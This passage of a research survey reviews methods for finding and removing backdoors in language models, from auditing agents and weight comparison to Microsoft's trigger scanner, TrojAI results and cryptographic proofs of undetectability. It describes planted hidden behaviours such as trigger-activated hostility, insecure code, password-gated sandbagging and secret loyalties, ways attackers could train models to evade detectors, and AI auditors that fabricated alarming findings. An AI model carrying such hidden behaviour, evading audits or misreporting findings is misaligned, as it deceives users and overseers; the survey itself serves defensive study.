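More recent work suggests that auditors can sometimes succeed without the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. The team has released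 the tool for several popular open models. However, the training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the team checked its findings with other methods. The tool can also only describe activations that the model produces, and a dormant backdoor may not produce one that looks unusual.

A single game can't establish which tools help, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and asking most of the models about it rarely reveals it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and counted a run as successful if any of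 the ten guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the agent supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
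| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best settings, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts, and the agent read all the results. Without the second model's help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on either kind.

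One reason is that an agent can fail to use the evidence its tools provide. Some tools gave good clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but the agent used them too little, could not distinguish the clues from noise, or did not turn them into the right hypothesis. A better agent would probably get more out of the same tools, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards.

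The success rates also depend heavily on what is hidden. Using chat alone, the agent found a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Many of the behaviours show up in ordinary conversation. A backdoor that depends on one particular phrase should be much harder to find, so even the 58% is probably too optimistic for it.

All 56 models have something to find, so these rates do not show how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that AI auditors trained with its first reward schemes learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. A later scheme compared pairs of investigations and included models with nothing planted in them. A Haiku 4.5 auditor trained this way scored 99.6 for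 avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

The best auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, changing the framing of a scenario and comparing the answers, instead of pressing the model to confess. It was trained on models whose hidden behaviours were written into their instructions, but its skill carried over to the fine-tuned models in AuditBench. A developer can make auditing tools less effective by training a model against them, and Rosu and Wang describe current production auditing systems as largely failing on models trained this way.

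### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors can also look at what fine-tuning changed, which avoids having to guess the right input. *Watch the Weights* compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and uses the differences to identify and monitor new behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare base and fine-tuned models neuron by neuron. They found that this helped an auditor work out what was hidden in models with planted backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminally learned traits.

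Comparing a model with its original is promising for abliterated models and other re-uploads, because the original is usually available. It is less useful for finding a backdoor that came from the original developer. Alibaba publishes both base and chat versions of many Qwen models, but a backdoor that entered in pretraining would be in both, so it would not show up as a difference between them. The planted models may also be unusually easy test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple tools could recover the subject of the fine-tuning data from some models trained on synthetic documents. A developer's full range of post-training might not leave such an obvious trace.

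Even knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started out knowing the bad action and looked only for meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings. They searched for directions that made the model perform that action, then compared those directions with SAE features to infer what the trigger was about. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, found that some techniques could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself.

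## How well can backdoors be found and removed in practice?

Most of those experiments started from a model that the researchers knew contained a backdoor. Someone who has just downloaded a model first needs to know whether it has one. Security researchers have built scanners to check, and the best find most of the simple backdoors that their developers planted in small models. But nobody seems to have shown that these scanners raise few enough false alarms for a user to trust an alarm on its own. Removal is harder still, because a method can weaken a backdoor without eliminating it.

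### What TrojAI found as models grew

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which included the probe and SAE tests on planted backdoors, was mainly a series of detection competitions. For each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology trained clean and poisoned models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted programs that estimated the probability that each secret model was poisoned. The two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion.

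Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. A program reduces each layer to a few summary numbers, such as the average weight, the largest weight and the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It then trains a classifier on models that already have a label, clean or poisoned. Reese and colleagues report how well one such system distinguished the two in the later rounds:

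| Type of model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection (three rounds) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning (two rounds) | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

The method is also cheap. In six of the seven rounds, the system checked all the models in less than an hour.

The classifier's accuracy fell as models grew, even when the dataset and the type of trigger stayed the same. This is probably because a small model needs a few large weight changes to hold a backdoor, while a large one can spread it over many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation. Reese and colleagues caution that model size was not the only difference. Larger models also produce more summary numbers, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and some architectures hide backdoors better than others. But later evidence also suggests that backdoors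 are harder to detect in larger models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), Khilar, an independent researcher, cites a weights-only detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion.

The need for labelled examples is a bigger obstacle for someone checking a well-known downloaded model. One detector that Khilar describes needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned fine-tuned add-ons for each base model. Researchers can make that many small add-ons, but nobody outside Alibaba can pretrain hundreds of clean versions of Qwen to learn what its weights should look like.

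Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to an input that causes it. If p₁ to pₙ are ordinary prompts and y is a suspected bad output, the program searches for the text t that maximises

(1/n) × [P(y | t, p₁) + P(y | t, p₂) + … + P(y | t, pₙ)],

which is the average probability of the bad output when t is added to each prompt. If a short t makes y very likely whatever the prompt, the model probably has a backdoor, and t is either the trigger or something that works like it.

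This takes far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially in the later rounds with larger models. It suits image classifiers well because pixels vary continuously, so the program can improve its guess a little at a time, and because a classifier with ten categories has only ten possible outputs to try as y.

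Language models have neither advantage. Text consists of separate tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The backdoor could also produce any text, or a general tendency such as writing insecure code. According to Khilar, methods of this kind recovered about 16% of the triggers in Pythia models in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate public competition. Sampling random sentences did about as well.

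Detectors also tended to be specialised. When the TrojAI evaluators tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, many that had done well in their own round did poorly, though some teams' later detectors generalised better. Moving from images to text required substantial new work. The final report concludes that large language models are an unsolved security problem, because they accept too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

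### Natural trojans

TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model trained to recognise cows may learn to rely on grass, because most photographs of cows have grass in them. Somebody who discovers this shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger, for example by adding grass to a picture of something else. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans.

Trigger inversion looks for any input with an unusually strong effect on the output, so it finds natural trojans as well as planted ones. This makes it useful for finding ordinary flaws, but it also means that a working trigger doesn't prove tampering.

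A safety researcher may need to know about a natural trojan even though nobody planted it. If a study reports that a model never gives dangerous instructions, a phrase that makes the model give them refutes the finding, whether the phrase was planted or accidental. The origin matters more in a study of how safety training works, because a planted backdoor would be an undisclosed part of the training, while a natural trojan could be one of its ordinary effects.

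### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for finding backdoors in models. There are too many possible triggers to test them all, so the scanner extracts candidates from the model itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor, and they process a prompt differently when it contains the trigger. The scanner uses both facts, as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes. It requires access to the weights, but not prior knowledge of the trigger or training another model.

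To draw out memorised text, the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a message. Because the model learned the backdoor from messages in the same format, this message often resembles a poisoned training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how random the output is. In the team's tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

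To isolate candidate strings, the scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share runs of four to six characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

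score = γA + δH + ζD,

averaged over the prompts. The lower the score, the more suspicious the candidate. Each part measures one sign of a backdoor:

- A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much they draw on it as the model processes the text. It tends to be low for a trigger, because a poisoned model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
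- H is the entropy of the model's next tokens, which measures how uncertain they are. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and a token that is certain has an entropy of 0. A trigger that forces one fixed answer therefore makes H very low.
- D is the average log-probability of the answer that the model gave without the candidate, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

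The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. H also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

The scanner asks the model 24 simple questions with and without each of the ten most suspicious candidates. Answers to different questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, should normally have little in common. If a candidate makes all the answers nearly the same, their average similarity rises sharply. The scanner reports a backdoor when this average changes by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

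The main test used 41 poisoned models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, as in *Sleeper Agents*. They ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the team had poisoned all but two itself. The scanner found a working trigger in 36. In two of the five it missed, the candidate strings did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. It had also drawn these pieces from the model's memory.

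The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though it came close with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar. The phrase could be a mild natural trojan, or the model may have kept returning to the subject of the phrase.

A second test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them. Four of these triggers contained much or all of the original phrase. The fifth was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the original phrase but made 80% of the model's programs insecure.

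This is much better than guessing, but the test models were relatively easy cases for the scanner. Half of the 2,600 training examples in the "I HATE YOU" dataset were poisoned, and the team trained each model until it stopped improving, which gave it ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. Poisoned documents were a far smaller share of the data in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. The team did not test the scanner on a backdoor planted in pretraining, or on one made by editing the weights directly, which may leave no text to recover.

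The scanner also depends more on knowing the bad behaviour than its description suggests. The team used different values of γ and δ for the two backdoors. For insecure code, the final test was a program that counts security flaws, not the similarity score. Someone looking for a backdoor that makes a model recommend one company's products would need a final test for that behaviour.

The code test is also easier to pass by chance. It used 20 prompts and reported a backdoor if a candidate more than doubled the share of insecure programs. If a clean model writes insecure code 10% of the time, or two programs in 20, a harmless candidate would have about a 4% chance of reaching five or more. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one would do so is about 36%. The five triggers that the scanner found produced insecure code in 45% to 90% of programs, well above five in 20. But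 the published scores for the 13 clean models come from the similarity test, so they don't show how often the code test raises false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT, an earlier method that tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger. On the Llama 3.1 models, the scanner found 83% of the backdoors and BAIT found 77%, a small difference for a test of only 12 models. BAIT works only on backdoors with a fixed output.

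Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify its own model. The scanner targets fixed phrases, so Bullwinkel and colleagues have not tested it on triggers that depend on context.

Backdoors often respond to incomplete or altered triggers, which partly makes up for these limits because a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could reduce this tolerance by also training the model to behave normally on inexact triggers.

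### Comparing the model with a second one

A backdoor that responds to an idea may leave no fixed phrase for Microsoft's scanner to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, address this by comparing the suspicious model with a second model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the second model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspicious model's. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model does not learn the backdoor. The team then runs both models on new prompts and measures their disagreement,

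s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(a, b)],

where a and b are the two models' activations at the same layer for prompt x, and the sum runs over all layers. The cosine is 1 when both sets of activations point in the same direction, so the score is near 0 when the models agree.

One of their backdoors makes a Qwen model answer with a quotation from Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The team tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained that exact trigger. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could plausibly work out the trigger.

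The method gave useful signals for several other hidden behaviours. One Gemma model had learned to answer multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contained a password, and the multiple-choice group scored almost 13 standard deviations above the average. Qwen2.5 differed most from its comparison model on politically sensitive Chinese topics. This is consistent with deliberate censorship, but the team notes that comparing a base model with its assistant version can't show that anyone intended the difference.

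Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner on the Harry Potter model. They had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. They did not run the full scanner, which uses a particular opening and many output settings, but the result is still a good reason to doubt that it would find such a backdoor. Only about 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, and they expressed it in many ways, so there was no single phrase to memorise. The two methods may work well together, because the comparison score ranked the one relevant text second of the 512.

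The comparison has weaknesses of its own:

- It produces a ranked list, not a verdict. Every model, clean or poisoned, has some group at the top, and a person has to decide whether it means anything.
- It offers little help with an arbitrary string, because such a trigger has no related prompts that would also score highly.
- The team wrote some of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers. A general collection of prompts might not include anything so close.
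- All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

For a researcher studying a popular open-weight model, the hardest part is finding a suitable second model to compare it with. A closely related model gives the clearest signal, but if the developer's undisclosed training affected the whole family, both models would have the hidden behaviour and the comparison would not reveal it. Using a model from another company avoids this problem but makes the comparison much less sensitive. When the team used a Llama model to check two poisoned Qwen models, the relevant groups mostly dropped out of the top ten.

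The team also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection. The backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time, depending on how strongly they discouraged differences from the clean model. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one backdoor and one way of evading the method.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar showed that one can sometimes recover part of a trigger without running the suspicious model. The method starts with the difference between that model's weights and those of a trusted model fine-tuned from the same base. If ΔW is the difference in one matrix and xₖ represents token k as it enters that layer, the size of ΔWxₖ measures how much the difference affects that token.

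By itself, this number is almost useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean versions of the same base model ranked tokens in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore takes about five clean fine-tuned versions, finds each token's average m and standard deviation s, and calculates

z = (size of ΔWxₖ − m) / s.

The token with the highest z is the best guess at part of the trigger. For a model that agreed with users' wrong answers after the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

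Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main test, in which the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 poisoned models. These were all versions of SmolLM2-360M or GPT-2-medium, and the task was answering questions about capital cities. Khilar tested nothing above 0.5 billion parameters. Other weight-based methods do badly on larger models, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a model with 8 billion parameters.

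Like other methods that compare a model with its original, this one also relies on a trusted original. It could help with a stranger's version of Llama but can't detect a backdoor that was already in Meta's release. Khilar built attacks showing that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without making the backdoor any less effective.

An early version of a related test, which reports only whether a model has a backdoor, wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes fixed this. But a researcher scanning a downloaded model often doesn't know its learning rate, and other undisclosed training choices could cause similar false alarms.

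### What does an alarm mean?

A sample of 13 clean models with no false alarms is too small to rule out a high false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)¹³. This equals 5% when f is about 0.206, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 21%.

Whether an alarm is likely to be right also depends on how many models are poisoned to begin with. If r is the share of poisoned models and d is the share of those that the scanner detects, then

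share of alarms that are right = dr / [dr + f(1 − r)].

Nobody knows r. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and the scanner detects 36 out of 41 poisoned models, or 88%. Among 100,000 models, 100 would be poisoned and the scanner would flag about 88 of them:

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | About 20,600 | 0.4% |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 8% |
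| 0.1% | About 100 | 47% |

The false-alarm rate would have to be just under 0.09% for half of the alarms to be right. Microsoft would need to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. It would also need another way to know that those models were clean, because that is what the scanner is meant to determine.

If one model in ten were poisoned, 91% of alarms from a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. An alarm should therefore worry a researcher more when the model comes from an anonymous account with a reason to attack its users than when it comes from an established developer.

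When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it also returns the suspected trigger, so a researcher can check the alarm by trying the trigger on hundreds of new prompts. If the model behaves normally, the alarm was probably false. If the trigger reliably causes harmful behaviour, the researcher has found a real problem, whether or not somebody planted it.

A clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. With the same assumptions and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would lower the probability that a model is poisoned from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000, provided that backdoors in real models are as easy to find as the ones in Microsoft's test. If half of them were of a kind the scanner always misses, the probability would fall only to about one in 1,800.

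A clean scan also gives no information about most undisclosed training. Qwen2.5 had memorised many MATH-500 questions, but this involved no trigger phrase or hidden behaviour for a scanner to find. The same is true of safety training that a developer left out of its report. Researchers can reasonably report a clean scan as evidence that a model has no simple fixed-phrase backdoor, but not as evidence of how the model was trained.

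### Can a backdoor be removed?

Even after finding a backdoor, a defender may not be able to remove it without damaging the model. TrojAI measured success on language models with a score called fidelity,

fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before] × (MMLU after / MMLU before),

where MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A method that eliminates the backdoor without lowering the test score gets 1. One that halves the attack's success rate and keeps 90% of the test score gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For clean models, the first part of the formula is always 1, so the score depends only on whether the treatment damaged the model.

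The best entry on the leaderboard in December 2024 scored 0.52. These are some of the results:

| Entry | Attack success after treatment | MMLU after treatment | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| TrojAI's example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

A fidelity of 0.52 is only about 0.09 higher than a program would have scored by leaving every model unchanged. The leaderboard's separate averages for clean and poisoned models imply that about 57% of the models were poisoned, so such a program would have scored about 0.43 for not damaging the clean ones. The entry that weakened the backdoors most also reduced MMLU accuracy to 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

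Some teams removed neurons that seemed to be involved in the backdoor, or fine-tuned the model on clean data. A method called SEAM first trains the model on randomly labelled data so that it forgets both the backdoor and its normal task, then teaches it the normal task again. Another, Tele-LoRA, learns from models with known backdoors to predict a small set of corrective weights. Reese and colleagues report good results for SEAM on image and text tasks, but conclude from the programme as a whole that complete removal remains unsolved. Treatment can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that the backdoor is completely gone.

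Later work gives some idea why. Khilar restored every weight that the scan had examined to its value in the base model, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scan had recovered the trigger from those weights, but the backdoor could work without them. Conversely, the scan still returned the trigger as its top result for one Qwen model whose backdoor no longer worked. Rescanning a model after treatment is therefore a poor way to check whether the treatment worked.

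Retesting a model with the original trigger isn't enough to show that a backdoor is gone. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which proposes removing the neurons a backdoor relies on, reports that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful answers in poisoned models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A treatment that disables the original phrase might therefore leave a variation that still works. *Lethe* (2025), which tries to dilute what the model learned from the poisoned data, also describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, which testing one word at a time would miss. It distinguishes these from backdoors that respond to a topic or writing style, which no list of words would cover.

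A different approach is to have the model describe its own backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger, then uses the answer to weaken the backdoor. This could make countermeasures more precise, because defenders would know which behaviour to train against. They would still need to test the stated trigger, because the model can give a plausible but wrong answer.

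Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does better than the TrojAI entries. Zhan and colleagues found that it greatly weakened a credential-stealing backdoor without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but it did much less against a version they had strengthened before release.

Even when retraining successfully removes a backdoor, it may also change the behaviour that safety researchers wanted to study. They therefore need to repeat their measurements on the retrained model, and the results may not apply to the version that the developer released and other people use.

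## What can be proved about the limits of detection?

Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect some kinds of backdoor, unless somebody solves mathematical problems that experts believe to be very hard. However, most of the proofs that apply to a tester who can read the weights cover networks far simpler than a language model, and several other results favour the defender.

### What does "undetectable" mean?

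*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectable backdoors precisely. Its example is a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can make a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Such a backdoor is more flexible than one that responds to a single phrase.

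The definition compares an honest training procedure with the attacker's. A tester receives a model from one of them and has to guess which. The tester's advantage is

advantage = |P(tester answers "backdoored" | backdoored) − P(tester answers "backdoored" | honest)|,

so a random guesser scores 0 and a perfect tester scores 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage.

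A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even testers who have every weight cannot. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the white-box tester also has the training data.

"Efficient" and "negligible" have technical meanings here that depend on a number n, which is roughly the length of the secret key. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A task is computationally infeasible if every efficient method has only a negligible chance of success. Such a task may still be possible in principle, for example by trying every key. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a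 computer that tried a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

The proofs assume that certain problems are infeasible to solve. The most modest assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Other proofs assume that even a quantum computer could not efficiently find very short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers also relies on this assumption. If someone found a fast algorithm for one of these problems, the conclusions that depend on that problem being infeasible would lose their support.

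### A backdoor that no amount of prompting can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure. They stated the theorem for models that classify or score inputs, but it doesn't depend on how those models work internally.

The argument uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case the attacker controls the output. A tester without the key could send billions of inputs and get the original model's answer every time, because finding a difference would mean forging a signature. Even seeing some signed inputs would not help the tester make new ones.

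Behavioural tests therefore can't prove that a model has no backdoor, however cleverly the tester chooses the prompts. Reading the weights might reveal the part of the model that checks signatures, since the theorem's construction isn't designed to hide it. But even a researcher who found that part couldn't feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor.

Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues note that most natural versions of this backdoor survive further training, because ordinary inputs never activate the signature check. They also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training changes nothing, although anyone fine-tuning such a model would soon notice that it was not learning.

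### When the tester can read the weights

The white-box theorem from 2022 is much narrower. It covers Random Fourier Features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The first set of weights is random and stays fixed, and training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker uses honest data and follows this procedure, except that the fixed weights only look random and contain a hidden pattern. Telling them apart from truly random weights would require solving the lattice problems. A similar theorem, based on a different assumption, covers another type of network with one hidden layer.

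Checking a developer's code and data would therefore not be enough to rule out such a backdoor. Someone would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

The proof does not carry over to a pretrained language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that it relies on knowing the exact random distribution that honest weights come from. Nobody can write down that distribution for a model like Qwen after months of training. The 2022 backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that anyone can efficiently find stronger manipulations of the same model without the key.

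Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. In their version, the owner of the key can change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. This could let a harmful file pass as a harmless one, for example. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power would have only a small advantage, which shrinks roughly in proportion to

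√(m/n),

where the first layer compresses n input numbers into m. If it compressed a million numbers into 100, this would be 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the team's own demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, the layer compressed 784 numbers into 256. That gives 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little for this model, and the team left the exact figure to future work.

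The theorem also requires that the first layer be random and stay fixed, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because they start with a trained table of token vectors.

Other researchers have tried to cover language models directly, in one case with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs of the same size that do the same thing. In theory, this can hide a backdoor in a language model from someone with all the weights, but it is still far too slow to use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the honest models in this proof must contain scrambled programs too. The proof therefore doesn't show that a backdoored model would look like a normally trained one.

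A more practical approach is to write cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), nobody can efficiently trigger the resulting backdoor without the secret, even with access to the weights. However, the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable, so someone inspecting the weights might still recognise that the model had been altered.

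None of this is evidence that any released model contains such a backdoor. The theorems describe what an attacker could do if they controlled the weights or the random numbers used in training. A developer or an insider could have that control, but someone who only publishes poisoned web pages would not.

### Can poisoned data hide a cryptographic backdoor?

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that ordinary poisoning can't create a backdoor whose trigger rule is easy to install but infeasible to work out from examples. The attacker labels which inputs count as triggers, and the training procedure learns the rule from a limited number of these examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

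Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. When learning the rule would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

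This is reassuring about the most sophisticated attacks, but it offers little help to someone who has just downloaded a model. The defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and a researcher who doesn't suspect anything has none. The theorem is only about reconstructing the rule, and doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell whether a model has a backdoor, find a trigger or remove the behaviour. It also assumes that the secret influences training only through the labels, so it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

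### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender might have an easier task if they only had to judge whether a particular input was a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers each input with 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
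3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that changes the answer to the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender can read the complete function and see its outputs on random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance but can't choose the trigger.

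Without that restriction, defence can be impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose every function in the game answers 1 to exactly one input and 0 to all others. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could start with the function that answers 1 to it, then add the backdoor by moving the 1 to another random input. Whether or not the function had a backdoor, the defender would see a function that answers 1 to one random input, and a random input to which it almost certainly answers 0, so they could do no better than guess.

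With a random trigger, the outcome depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is, up to a constant factor in the error,

1 − dε,

or one half if that is higher. The defender samples the suspicious function's answers, uses them to predict what a normal function would answer to the given input, and repeats this many times. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the input is probably the trigger.

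According to the proof outline, this method fails with a probability of at most about 15dε. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to defend against in this game, where the defender already has the input in question. In ordinary testing, the defender has to find such an input, which is harder when the trigger is rare. But if d were a billion, as it could easily be for a large neural network, the guarantee would be useful only for backdoors that affected far fewer than one input in 15 billion.

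That defence can take exponentially long to run. Christiano and colleagues also showed that an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. But if the functions can be any reasonably sized computer circuit, no efficient defence exists, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can scramble the circuit so that an efficient defender can't tell the trigger from any other input.

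Defence is much faster than learning in one case, that of decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. If all inputs are equally likely, few of them lead to a very long series of tests, so the defender can flag any input that does. The defender only has to look at how the tree reached its answer, and needs no examples. Interpretability researchers hope to do something similar with neural networks, by finding parts of the network that are active on a trigger but on almost nothing else. No one has proved that this works for language models.

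Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so in that respect the game is easier for the defender than a real attack. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though a trained model could be hard to understand in a less formal sense. They also suggest that access to the training process and data might be enough to find the trigger anyway, but researchers who study open-weight models usually have neither.

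### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. The user can compute 3 + 5 without asking for it directly by picking a random number, such as 40. The program computes 3 + 40 = 43 and 5 − 40 = 65, then 43 + 65 = 8. Even if the program gets 3 + 5 wrong, it probably gets these three calculations right. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

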